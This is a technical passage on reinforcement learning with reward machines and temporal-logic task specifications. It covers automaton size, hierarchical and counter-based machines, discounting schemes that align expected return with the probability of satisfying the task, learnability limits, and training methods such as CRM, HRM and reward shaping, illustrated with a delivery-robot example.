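The LTLf task "A held at the tenth step from the end" shows how much larger a deterministic automaton can be than a non-deterministic one. A non-deterministic automaton needs 11 states, because at any step where A holds it can treat that step as the tenth from the end and count the remaining nine. A deterministic automaton must be ready for the run to end at any step, so it has to record whether A held at each of the last ten steps, as with the reward for "P held n steps ago". There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records, and each needs its own state. If two runs have records that differ at some step, both can continue in the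 same way until that step is the tenth from the end, and then one should pass and the other should fail.

Typical robot formulas produce automata far smaller than the worst case. The delivery formula has three temporal operators, and its automaton has four states, including "failed". A sequence of nested "eventually" operators needs one more state than it has steps, and all bans, such as the one on broken decorations, can share one failed state. The number of states grows much faster for an unordered list such as "F a and F b and F c", which needs 2ⁿ states for n places.

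An endless patrol of the same places needs far fewer states. For "G F A and G F B" and so on over ten rooms, 11 states are enough, because the automaton can wait for the rooms in a fixed order. If the robot visits B while the automaton is waiting for A, the automaton can ignore that visit, because the robot has to visit B again later.

### Leaving out pairs and merging states

Software can add each pair to the table when the robot first reaches it, rather than building the whole product in advance. A robot that starts in the hall of the corridor reaches only four of the six pairs in the table.

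Hau and Abate compute product states only as they need them, which avoids building pairs that never occur. They conclude that this avoids any scalability problem from the automaton, but the robot still has just as much to learn about the pairs it meets. A robot exploring ten unordered errands can meet all 1,024 machine states. Without a list of all the pairs, software also can't search the product before training to find those from which success is impossible.

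Minimising merges machine states that give the same rewards for every future sequence of labels. This preserves every return but, like progression, can merge states that represent different kinds of failure.

For n unordered errands, minimising the machine can't reduce it below 2ⁿ states. Suppose the mail is done in one state but not in another. Doing every errand that remains in the first state completes the task from there, but from the second state it leaves the mail undone, so the two states can't be merged.

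A designer who knows the building can merge more states. According to *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, several machines can encode the same reward function and differ only on label sequences that the environment never produces. If the only route to the mail room passes the coffee machine, the robot never has the mail without the coffee, so the designer can drop the state for having only the mail. But the smaller machine may give wrong rewards if someone opens a second door to the mail room.

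### Splitting the task into several machines

The designer can write ten machines with two states each, "to do" and "done", instead of one machine with 1,024 states. This is much less to write, but a policy that uses all ten machine states still has to cover 1,024 combinations.

The learning problem shrinks only if the robot learns a separate policy for each errand. With ten errands and 10,000 poses, that makes 100,000 errand-pose pairs. However, each policy covers only its own errand, so something else has to choose the order. Suppose a robot has one errand 3 steps to its west and two to its east, at 2 and 8 steps. Always going to the nearest remaining errand takes 18 steps, while starting with the one to the west takes 14.

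*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) lets one machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. A call stack records where to resume when the called machine finishes. In the paper's crafting game, the machine for making a book calls the machines for paper and leather, in either order, and then requires a visit to one more location. No machine may call itself, directly or through other machines.

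They prove that a single flat machine can replace any hierarchy, but that its size can grow exponentially with the number of levels. For example, suppose the lowest machine requires two events in order, and each machine above it calls the one below twice. With ten levels of three states each, the hierarchy has 30 states. The whole task is a sequence of 1,024 events, so the flat machine needs 1,025 states.

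The difference between a hierarchy and a flat machine matters when software has to infer the machine from traces. For one two-level task, their method found a hierarchy in 1.5 seconds and a flat machine in 3.2, while three other methods took 17 to 348 seconds to find a flat one. For three more complex tasks, it learned hierarchies in a few minutes at most, but learning a useful flat machine was infeasible. When they supplied the machines by hand, simulated robots also learned the two harder tasks faster with a hierarchy, but it made little difference on the simplest task.

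The drawback is that the robot optimises each subtask separately. It may take the shortest path to the paper even if a slightly longer one would leave it beside the leather. A large library of callable machines also slows down the search for new ones. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues limited the library to the machines each task needed, learning in the crafting game became five to seven times faster.

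### Counters and stacks

In the main example of *Counting Reward Automata*, a robot on a grid visits the letter A until the letter turns into B, then must visit C as many times as it visited A. The machine needs two ordinary states and one counter. It raises the counter at each A, lowers it at each C, and gives the reward when the count returns to zero.

Counters make the machine easier to write but don't necessarily make the task easier to learn, because their values are still part of the product. A counter's upper limit is the maximum run length times the largest amount one transition can add. With runs of 100 steps and increases of 1, three counters allow about a million combinations. In the drinks example, three counters can replace most of the 9,261 states, but the robot still faces 9,261 combinations of open orders.

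Counters also make a reward machine harder to check. A machine with two unbounded counters can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a machine will ever reach a given state. Software can still check all runs up to a fixed length.

In an example from *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, a robot finds a treasure in a maze and must return by exactly the path it took. The machine adds each outward move to a stack and removes one for each step back. If the outward path has at most 20 moves, each in one of four directions, about 1.5 trillion stacks are possible. But the top item alone determines the next move home, so a policy that uses only that item has to distinguish five cases: the four directions and an empty stack.

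In tests on mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, policies based on the top item of the stack learned the task in all three. Policies that used the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest. A version with counters, trained by ordinary Q-learning, also succeeded only in the smallest. This was partly because it stored the path as one large number, built up by repeated small additions, so many runs probably hit the time limit.

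A robot that uses only the top of the stack can earn less reward. In a delivery test, the stack held the types of place still to visit, such as a clothing store. The grid could contain several places of each type, so the best store to choose may depend on where the robot must go next. Among the robots trained with a hierarchical method on eight deliveries, those that could use the top two items learned fastest.

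The paper gives a test for whether the top k items are enough. Software solves the product with the full stack, up to a maximum length, and checks whether all states with the same top k items also have the same value and the same best actions. This requires solving the product that the shortcut is meant to avoid. The test can also reject a policy that works, because with γ below 1 a long way home is worth less than a short one, so two stacks with the same top item can have different values even when the best move is the same.

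### Learning errands that can come in any order

A stack doesn't help with an unordered list, because the robot may finish any item next. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case with three kinds of machine. In its running example, a robot collects boxes from a grid and takes them to a station one at a time.

A numeric reward machine receives a signal about a count, here the number of boxes left to collect. The signal shows whether the count has just fallen, reached its goal, or done neither. The designer can use the same few states for two boxes or for eight. But one state covers many stages of the task, so software has to expand the machine before the robot can learn from it.

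The simplest expansion gives each order of collection its own states. With two boxes, it has seven states before the task ends. With six boxes, it would have 3,193 states if built the same way.

An agenda reward machine labels each state with the remaining subtasks, the current objective and the distance from the initial state, then merges states with identical labels. This leaves six states for two boxes and 126 for six boxes, so the number still roughly doubles with each extra box.

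A coupled reward machine splits each state according to which subtask could come next. If two boxes remain, the robot is in "fetch box 1" and "fetch box 2" at the same time, and each step updates what it has learned about both. The robot learns one policy per subtask, whatever else remains, so the main table grows only linearly with the number of subtasks.

A separate table stores the fewest steps the robot has ever needed to finish from each machine state. In the example, starting with box 2 takes 10 steps and starting with box 1 takes 12, so the robot fetches box 2 first. The table still grows exponentially with the number of errands. For ten unordered errands it has 5,120 entries, one for each set of remaining errands and each choice of the next. But it doesn't include the robot's pose, so it is much smaller than a table of 10 million pairs.

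Levina and colleagues tested the method in simulation on three tasks: collecting two to eight boxes, taking coffee to two to six offices, and touching two to five moving balls in any order. Learning was fastest with the coupled machines on all three. Their running time grew linearly with the number of subtasks, while that of methods that update every machine state grew exponentially. The unmerged machines ran out of memory above five boxes, but merging makes ordinary reward machines much smaller, so a better comparison is with the agenda machines, which the coupled machines also outperformed.

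Training separate policies could again produce a robot that does each subtask well but the whole task poorly. In the ball task, the robot may need to slow down before touching one ball so that it is ready for the next. Levina and colleagues therefore based the reward for each subtask on the length of the whole run, and gave the full reward of 1 only when a run matched the shortest so far. Without this adjustment, the robot settled on worse policies in the ball task. They turned the adjustment off for the box and office tasks, where they treated the subtasks as independent.

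The paper claims that the method finds the best solution only in deterministic environments. The separate table records the fewest steps any run has taken so far, and that run may have been lucky. If a shortcut has a door that is open one time in ten, a single quick run through it can make that route look best from then on. The planned change is to record the expected number of steps instead.

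## Setting rewards and discount so that the best policy does the task

The product makes the reward Markovian, so an algorithm such as Q-learning can look for the policy with the highest expected return. That policy isn't always the one most likely to complete the task, because with discounting, delay lowers the expected return just as a risk of failure does.

### A slow certain route and a fast risky one

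Suppose the delivery robot has its coffee and can choose between two routes to the office. Route A takes 20 steps and always succeeds. Route B takes 2 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9, but otherwise the robot breaks a decoration and the task fails for good. Delivery earns 1, and γ applies once for each step of the route. At γ = 0.9, the expected returns are:

- route A: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12
- route B: 0.9 × 0.9² ≈ 0.73

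The best policy takes route B, although route A satisfies the specification more often. Route A has the higher return only if γ²⁰ > 0.9γ², or γ¹⁸ > 0.9, so γ must exceed about 0.994.

The discount therefore determines how much risk the robot accepts to save time. At γ = 0.99, it accepts up to a 17% lower chance of success to save 18 steps. If route B succeeded 99.9% of the time, γ would have to exceed 0.9999 for the robot to prefer route A. No single value of γ works in every building, because the safe route can always be longer or the difference in risk smaller.

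Setting γ to 1 removes the bias against slow routes, and this works for tasks with a time limit. Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, give a single reward when the automaton first enters an accepting state. Without a discount, a successful run earns the full reward and any other run earns 0. The expected return is then the reward multiplied by the probability of success, so the policy with the highest expected return is the one most likely to succeed.

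However, the time limit becomes part of the task. With a limit of 15 steps, route A never succeeds, so route B is the right choice. The policy may also need the remaining time as an input, since a robot that could safely take route A at the start should take route B when only five steps remain. The robot also gets no extra reward for finishing sooner, since a delivery after 14 steps earns as much as one after 2.

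Without a time limit, setting γ = 1 can leave the learning algorithm with value estimates that are too high. If a robot can move back and forth between two cells, an estimate of 1 in each cell can keep the other's estimate at 1, even if the robot can never deliver from either. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that Q-learning may be unable to lower such estimates if they all start at 1.

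### Why counting successes fails for endless tasks

A patrol has no final delivery to reward. If the designer instead gave a reward of 1 each time the LDBA entered an accepting state, the robot would maximise how often it enters those states, rather than the probability that it keeps entering them forever.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, compare two policies. One guarantees an accepting transition every ten steps. The other has a 0.5 probability of making one at every step and a 0.5 probability of never making any. If each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, the reliable policy satisfies the task with probability 1 but earns an average of 0.1 per step, while the unreliable one earns 0.5.

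An earlier approach took its rewards from a deterministic Rabin automaton, whose acceptance rule consists of pairs. Each pair lists transitions that must eventually stop occurring and transitions that must recur forever. The approach used a separate reward function for each pair, and Hahn and colleagues found a task where all of these functions fail.

The delivery robot's task is to end up at either of two chargers and stay there, without ever entering a forbidden cell. Its first move takes it to one charger or the other with equal probability, so it can succeed every time by staying where it arrives. But if the reward is only for charger 1, a robot that reaches charger 2 leaves. That move takes it to the forbidden cell or back to the start with equal probability, so its overall probability of success is 2/3. Rewarding only charger 2 gives the same result. With an LDBA, the robot can wait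 until it reaches a charger and then take the ε-action for that charger.

### A small chance of moving to a rewarding sink

Hahn and colleagues add a sink state, which the robot can't leave, to the product. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise continues normally. Only reaching the sink earns a reward, so the best policy maximises the probability of getting there.

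A run with k accepting transitions reaches the sink with probability 1 − ζᵏ. At ζ = 0.99, this is about 0.05 for 5 transitions, 0.63 for 100, and 1 for infinitely many. The reliable policy above now correctly scores 1, and the unreliable one 0.5.

The method still overrates policies that make a few accepting transitions before they fail. Hahn and colleagues prove that the excess is at most (1 − ζ)f, where f is the expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its permanent pattern. The best policy for the new reward therefore has the highest satisfaction probability if

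(1 − ζ) × (largest f of any policy) < (gap between the best policy and the next best).

If the largest f is 50 and the gap is 0.01, ζ must exceed 0.9998. The robot then makes 5,000 accepting transitions on average before it receives a reward.

If some policy can satisfy the task with probability 1, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory, because only such a policy is certain to reach the sink. In practice, Q-learning can fail when ζ is low. In one test, the robot chose between a chain of states with accepting transitions all the way to a dead end and a chain that led to endless accepting transitions. At low values of ζ, Q-learning rated the two equally, even after 20,000 episodes. At ζ = 0.5, for example, a robot that makes 20 accepting transitions has less than one chance in a million of missing the sink, so the failing chain is worth almost as much as the right one. The learned policy chose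 the right chain reliably only at higher values of ζ.

### Separate discounts for accepting and other states

Bozkurt and colleagues get a similar effect without a sink. The robot receives a reward of 1 − γ_B in an accepting state, and the discount for that step is γ_B. In every other state, the reward is 0 and the discount is γ, which is much closer to 1.

If γ were exactly 1, a run that visited accepting states b times would earn

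(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + … + γ_Bᵇ⁻¹) = 1 − γ_Bᵇ.

This equals the probability of reaching the sink when ζ = γ_B. Keeping γ slightly below 1 gives Q-learning a unique solution, which avoids the problem of estimates that support each other.

The next table compares an ordinary discount of 0.99 with the values Bozkurt and colleagues used, γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. In both columns, the reward in accepting states is 0.01, and every successful run starts in an accepting state.

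| Policy | Satisfaction probability | Return, one discount | Return, two discounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting state every 10 steps, always | 1 | 0.105 | 0.991 |
| Accepting state every step, half the time | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Accepting state every 1,000 steps, always | 1 | 0.010 | 0.504 |

The unreliable policy has a higher return than both reliable ones under a single discount. Using two discounts reverses this, but the slow patrol's return is then only slightly higher than the unreliable policy's. If each round took 2,000 steps, the slow patrol's return would fall to 0.34, again below the unreliable policy's.

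For the expected return to approach the satisfaction probability, γ and γ_B must both approach 1 while the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) approaches 0. For example, the designer can set γ_B = 1 − √(1 − γ). Bozkurt and colleagues prove that above some threshold for γ, the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. But the threshold depends on the transition probabilities, which the robot doesn't know, so the designer can't get a value for γ from the proof.

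In a test of the method, a simulated robot slipped sideways on 20% of its moves. The shortest route to a safe final cell carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe one. After 100,000 training episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that reached a safe final cell with probability 1, so these discounts were high enough on that small grid.

Rewards that track acceptance correctly can still be too rare to learn from. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, objects that existing methods with optimality guarantees need too many samples and don't make clear how to choose their key settings. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, trained a simulated cart and pole with the two-discount method. One standard learning algorithm found no useful policy in any of its five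 runs of 100 million steps each.

One remedy is to replace yes-or-no labels with probabilities, so that the reward changes smoothly as the robot moves. The learner can then work out which way to adjust by using a simulator that calculates how each action affects the reward. Other algorithms that used this information reached returns above 0.8 out of 1 within 20 million steps. The method requires such a simulator, and the smoothed reward only approximates the original.

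### Average reward

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation*, remove the discount and maximise the long-run average reward per step. They cover ω-regular objectives, which include everything LTL can express.

The long-run average reward of an endless run isn't affected by any finite beginning, so the reward needs memory. Suppose the robot must visit the charger exactly once and can otherwise wait in the hall. If every waiting step earns the same reward, a robot that visits once and then waits forever has the same long-run average as one that waits from the start. A reward machine can distinguish them by giving 1 for each waiting step after the visit and 0 for each one before it.

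Le and colleagues choose one action for each state in the parts of the product where the robot could keep visiting accepting states forever. A robot that follows these actions keeps returning to an accepting state. It earns 1 per step while it follows them and nothing after it departs from them. If a patrol robot earned 1 per step just for being in one of these parts, it could stand in the hall and collect the full reward without patrolling.

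Except with probability 0, only successful runs can now have an average reward of 1. Any policy that succeeds can switch to the chosen actions once it reaches a suitable part of the product, and earn an average reward of 1 from then on. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest satisfaction probability. A policy within 0.01 of the best average reward is also within 0.01 of the best satisfaction probability.

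This construction requires the designer to know which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. If the designer doesn't know, the reward machine has to record every transition it has seen and revise the chosen actions when a new transition appears. With 30 possible transitions, there are about a billion different sets it could have seen. Le and colleagues acknowledge that this general version has exponential size.

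They also show how to learn the policy by solving a sequence of discounted problems. Problem k uses γ = 1 − 1/k, an error tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1, every solution after some point is optimal. In the example with two routes, γ passes the threshold of 0.994 at k = 172, but the robot would need to know the routes' lengths and risks to tell that it had passed the threshold.

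### What finite experience can't guarantee

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask which LTL tasks a robot can learn with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ, and the algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples must have a bound that depends only on ε, δ, the task, and the numbers of states and actions.

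They prove that this is possible only for formulas with a fixed horizon, meaning that a known number of steps is always enough to determine whether the run succeeds. "Reach the office within 50 steps" has a fixed horizon, but "eventually reach the office" and "never break a decoration" don't.

The argument uses two environments that a robot can't easily tell apart. Suppose the delivery robot stands between two levers. In one building, each pull of the left lever opens the office with probability p, and each pull of the right lever locks the robot in forever with probability p. Otherwise, a pull has no effect. In the other building, the levers are swapped. Always pulling the lever that can open the office succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, while always pulling the other lever never succeeds.

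If p is one in a million, the robot has about a 1% chance of seeing any effect in 10,000 pulls. If it sees none, it can only guess. More pulls don't solve the problem, because p could be even smaller.

Discounted rewards avoid this difficulty because a very late success adds almost nothing to the return. With p at one in a million and γ = 0.9, even the correct lever has an expected return of only about 0.00001, so a wrong guess lowers the expected return by at most that much. Discounting makes a guarantee possible by changing which mistakes count as serious. The same effect made the robot prefer the fast, risky route.

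In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) study whether software can turn a logical task into rewards without knowing the transition probabilities. They prove that if the MDP stays the same, some LTL tasks have no equivalent discounted reward machine. Even when the transformation can change the MDP, they find no robust way to turn "eventually reach" or "always avoid" tasks into discounted rewards. Robust here means roughly that a nearly optimal policy for the rewards must also be nearly optimal for the task.

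The two-route example helps explain why. Suppose route A now leads through a door that opens with a fixed probability at each step, while route B still succeeds 90% of the time but takes one step. A robot that waits at the door always succeeds eventually. Even at γ = 0.999, however, route B has the higher return if the door opens less than about once in 112 steps. For any discount the designer fixes in advance, route B will have the higher return if the door opens rarely enough.

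Alur and colleagues also rule out an equivalent average-reward machine that reads only labels. Le and colleagues' construction doesn't contradict this, because their machine also reads the environment's states and actions.

### Ways to recover a useful guarantee

These negative results concern guarantees that must hold in every possible environment, so a robot may still learn in a particular office where the doors open every minute. There are also several ways to get a weaker guarantee, or one that relies on more assumptions.

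The designer can give the task a deadline, such as "deliver within 200 steps." The horizon is then fixed, so finite experience can be enough, but a delivery at step 201 counts as a failure.

Another option is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If each lever has an effect at least once in 100 pulls on average, 299 pulls give a 95% chance of seeing it. If the minimum is one in 10,000, the robot needs about 30,000 pulls for the same chance. The guarantee holds only if the assumption is true, and the probability of a rare event such as a jammed wheel is difficult to bound in advance. Yang and colleagues note that other researchers make different assumptions about the environment, and that some algorithms instead return a range for the satisfaction probability. In the worst case, that range is too wide to be useful.

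The designer can also accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit, as in the average-reward method. Such a guarantee rules out an algorithm that settles permanently on the wrong answer, but it gives the designer no way to know when to stop training.

### Weighing success against time and energy

A robot that maximises only its probability of success may take a very long route to avoid a tiny risk. The simplest way to include time or energy is to subtract a cost from the reward. If each step costs c and there is no discount, the two original routes return:

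- route A: 1 − 20c
- route B: 0.9 − 2c

Route A is better only if the penalty per step, c, is below about 0.0056. With a penalty of 0.01, one failure is equivalent to 100 extra steps. Route A avoids one failure in ten runs, which is worth 10 steps per run, but it takes 18 more steps, so the robot chooses route B.

*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* extends this idea to parallel reward machines, multiplying each one's output by a weight the designer chooses and then adding the results. This works with ordinary learning algorithms, but the designer has to find suitable weights before seeing what the robot can achieve.

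A minimum success rate may be easier to state. Suppose the robot must take as few steps as possible while succeeding at least 95% of the time. Choosing each route half the time meets the requirement exactly, with an average of 11 steps. With a fixed penalty per step, this mixture would never score higher than both routes, because its score is the average of theirs.

The designer can also rank the goals strictly, so that the robot maximises success first and minimises energy use only among equally successful policies. It would then take route A even if the route had 20,000 steps. For an endless patrol, strict ranking can leave no best policy. A robot that rests for 10 steps between rounds satisfies the patrol formula, but so does one that rests for 100 steps or any longer finite time, and each longer rest uses less energy. Setting a maximum time between rounds fixes this. *Average Reward Reinforcement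 Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) considers endless tasks together with a long-run average reward.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the goals separate, so the designer can compare trade-offs before choosing. Suppose there is also a route C that takes 6 steps and succeeds 85% of the time. Route B is faster and safer, so the designer can discard route C, but the choice between A and B depends on how much a failure matters. *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Aronis, Dastani and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with reward machines, so that the separate goals can also depend on history.

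### Choosing a scheme

The choice of rewards and discount depends mainly on whether the task ends and whether speed matters. If the task has a real deadline, the designer should specify it, because a deadline allows both an undiscounted reward and a guarantee from finite experience.

| Task | Scheme | Setting to check |
|---|---|---|
| Finish by a deadline | Reward 1 for success, with no discount | Include the time left in the state |
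| Finish, preferably soon | Reward 1 for success, with an ordinary discount | To refuse a relative loss g in success for a saving of d steps, set γ above (1 − g)^(1/d) |
| Continue forever, where certain success seems possible | Small chance of moving to a rewarding sink | Start with a moderate ζ and raise it if the learned policy fails |
| Continue forever, where some risk is unavoidable | Separate discounts for accepting and other states | Raise γ until the measured success rate stops improving |
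| Continue forever, with all possible transitions known | Average reward with chosen actions | Allow for training with no known stopping point |
| Balance success against energy | Minimum success rate, or separate objectives | Decide how many failures the saving is worth |

For example, a designer who wouldn't give up 1% of deliveries to save 100 steps needs γ above 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.9999.

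## Training the policy

Once the designer has fixed the machine, the rewards and the discount, a standard learning algorithm can search the product for a good policy. The simplest approach treats the product like any other MDP. The other approaches usually need fewer steps because they also use the machine's rules, which the software can look up at any time.

### Q-learning on the product

On the product, Q-learning has one estimate, q(s, u, a), for each pair (s, u) and action a. When the robot receives reward r and lands in (s′, u′), the algorithm computes

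target = r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in the new pair. It then changes the old estimate to

q(s, u, a) + α × (target − q(s, u, a)).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. If the step ends the run, the target is only r. The robot sometimes takes a random action to keep exploring. In the grid tests by Toro Icarte and colleagues, it did so one time in ten.

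Learning is slow when rewards are rare. In the three-cell corridor, suppose all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first delivery changes only the estimate for stepping east from the hall with coffee, which rises to 0.5. The second delivery raises the estimate for the preceding step to 0.225. Each repeat of the same route extends the updates one step further back, so on a 40-step route the first step's estimate stays at 0 until the fortieth delivery.

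### Counterfactual experiences

Suppose the robot starts in the hall without coffee and steps east into the office. Q-learning records that the step earned a reward of 0. But the software has the reward machine's rules, so it can also work out what the same step would have earned with coffee.

Training with counterfactual experiences (CRM) does this after every real step. The software computes the label set once. For each machine state ū, it then looks up the next machine state ū′ and the reward r̄, and updates q(s, ū, a) towards

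r̄ + γ max q(s′, ū′, a′).

For the step into the office, the label set is {office}, and the two updates are:

| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Estimate for "east" before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (the real one) | u₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ (counterfactual) | delivered | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Before the robot has carried coffee, it has a useful estimate for the last step of a delivery, so it may have learned the way to the office by the time it first finds the coffee machine.

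The second row is correct only if the robot would have moved the same way with coffee. If a full cup makes it slower or more likely to slip, the designer has to include the load in the environment state. The robot then can't use a step with an empty tray to learn about steps with a full one, and CRM loses much of its advantage.

CRM also needs an off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that a different policy chose. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that CRM with tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if, as with ordinary Q-learning, the robot keeps trying every action in every pair of environment state and reward machine state.

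Their earlier method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state. When the estimates are stored in tables, QRM and CRM make identical updates. With neural networks, QRM trains one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. The two performed about equally well in a test with moving balls, but CRM needed a network with 1,024 units per layer, compared with 64 for each of QRM's networks. CRM is much easier to add to existing software, since the programmer only has to put the extra experiences in the store of past steps that the network learns from.

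### One sub-policy per transition

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) trains a sub-policy for each transition between machine states and a high-level policy that chooses which transition to attempt next. If the robot must bring both coffee and mail to the office, there are five sub-policies: coffee first, mail first, coffee after mail, mail after coffee, and the trip to the office. The full method also has sub-policies for staying in the same machine state, but Toro Icarte and colleagues left these out of their tests, along with those for transitions into failure.

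A sub-policy receives the machine's usual reward, plus a bonus when the machine makes the intended transition and, optionally, a penalty when it makes a different one. In the grid tests, the bonus was 1 and the penalty 0. The sub-policy stops when the machine changes state. If it ran for k steps and collected a discounted reward R, the target for the high-level choice is

R + γᵏ × (the best high-level estimate in the new pair).

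As in CRM, every real step updates all the sub-policies. The robot also gets a bonus at the end of each stage instead of waiting for the end of the task, so HRM often learns fastest early in training.

But HRM can converge to a worse policy than CRM. Suppose one coffee machine is 2 steps west of the robot, another is 4 steps east, and the office is 7 steps east. The best route uses the eastern machine and takes 7 steps. The sub-policy for getting coffee receives the same bonus at either machine, and discounting makes an earlier bonus worth more, so the robot goes west and the delivery takes 11 steps. The high-level policy can't correct this, because it has only one sub-policy for getting coffee. One remedy is to give the two coffee machines separate propositions and separate reward-machine states, so that the high-level policy can choose between them.

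In *T4NMTD*, Miao, Lu and colleagues address the problem by changing the target at the end of a stage. They group transitions that share a proposition and train one sub-policy per group, all in parallel. When the reward machine changes state, the target includes the next sub-policy's value for the robot's current position. In the example, at γ = 0.9, the route through the western coffee machine is then worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 at the start and the eastern route 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, which gives the coffee sub-policy an incentive to go east.

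### Shaping from the machine

Reward shaping adds an extra reward for each step, computed from a potential Φ:

extra reward = γΦ(new pair) − Φ(old pair).

Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential from the machine alone, treating it as a small MDP in which the robot can produce any label set. For the handwritten coffee machine at γ = 0.9, the best possible return is 1 from u₁ and 0.9 from u₀. The potential is the negative of this return, so it is −0.9 in u₀, −1 in u₁ and 0 in both terminal states.

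| Transition | Task reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ to u₀ (waiting) | 0 | 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| u₀ to u₁ (coffee) | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| u₀ to broken | 0 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| u₁ to u₁ (waiting) | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 |
| u₁ to delivered | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 |
| u₁ to broken | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |

The reward for waiting is slightly higher after the robot has coffee, which gives it an incentive to fetch the coffee. Breaking a decoration now earns a reward of 0.9 or 1.0, but the total rewards over whole runs show that this is not a serious mistake.

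| Run from u₀ | Shaped rewards | Shaped return | Original return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, hall, office | 0, 0.1, 2 | 0.09 + 1.62 = 1.71 | 0.81 |
| Coffee, hall, decoration | 0, 0.1, 1 | 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.9 | 0 |
| Decoration at once | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Waiting forever | 0.09, 0.09, … | 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9 | 0 |

Every return rises by the same 0.9. The potential that one step adds, the next step subtracts, so over n steps the extra rewards sum to

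γⁿΦ(last pair) − Φ(first pair).

The first term is 0 if the run ends in a terminal state and shrinks to 0 if the run never ends. That leaves −Φ(u₀) = 0.9, which is the same whatever the robot does, so the best policy doesn't change.

The cup-sensor loop from earlier now has no advantage either. Picking up the cup gives a reward of 0 and putting it down gives 0.9 × (−0.9) + 1 = 0.19, so the discounted total is 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171. Standing still for two steps without the cup gives 0.09 + 0.081, which is also 0.171.

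A time limit can invalidate the guarantee. If the simulator stops each run after 20 steps and the algorithm treats the stop as a real ending, waiting earns only 0.9 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.79, while breaking a decoration at once earns 0.9. A robot that hasn't yet learned to deliver therefore gets more reward by breaking a decoration than by waiting. If the time limit isn't part of the task, the programmer can prevent this by still adding γ max q(s′, u′, a′) to the target when the time limit ends a run.

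The guarantee also covers only the best policy, not the robot's behaviour during training. Early in training, the robot gets 0.9 immediately for breaking a decoration, whereas waiting earns that much only over many steps. Reversing the sign of the potentials lowers every return from u₀ by 0.9 instead. The reward is then −0.09 or −0.1 for each step of waiting and −0.9 or −1.0 for breaking a decoration, so the robot has an early reason to avoid the vases.

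Another weakness of a potential that depends only on the machine state is that it doesn't change within a stage, as Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) point out in *PlatoLTL*. The robot therefore earns the same 0.09 for a step towards the coffee machine as for a step away from it. The potential in *PlatoLTL* also depends on the environment state, through a rough measure of how close the robot is to its next subgoal. For example, if the potential is −0.1 times the distance in cells, a robot five cells away earns 0.14 for moving closer, 0.05 for standing still and −0.04 for moving away. Straight-line distance can lead the robot into a dead end and slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

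### The 2022 experiments

In the 2022 version of *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared these methods in four simulated environments. In one of them, HalfCheetah, the policy controls a two-legged running robot by setting the force at each of its six joints.

| Environment | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Office grid | Four tasks in rotation, 60 runs | CRM quickly reached the best policy; HRM led early but settled on a worse one |
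| Minecraft-like grid | Ten crafting tasks, ten random maps, six runs per map | Similar, with plain Q-learning much further behind |
| Water world | Ten tasks of touching moving coloured balls, ten maps, two runs per map | CRM finished best; HRM was faster at first |
| HalfCheetah, laps | Run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps, 20 runs | CRM averaged about 9 laps and HRM about 6 |
| HalfCheetah, one way | Pass four markers and reach a fifth, 20 runs | HRM took under 90 steps; CRM took 120 in some runs but was unreliable |

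Q-learning tables can't handle joint forces, which vary continuously, so the HalfCheetah tests used a neural-network method called DDPG. On its own, DDPG performed no better than random on the lap task, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing.

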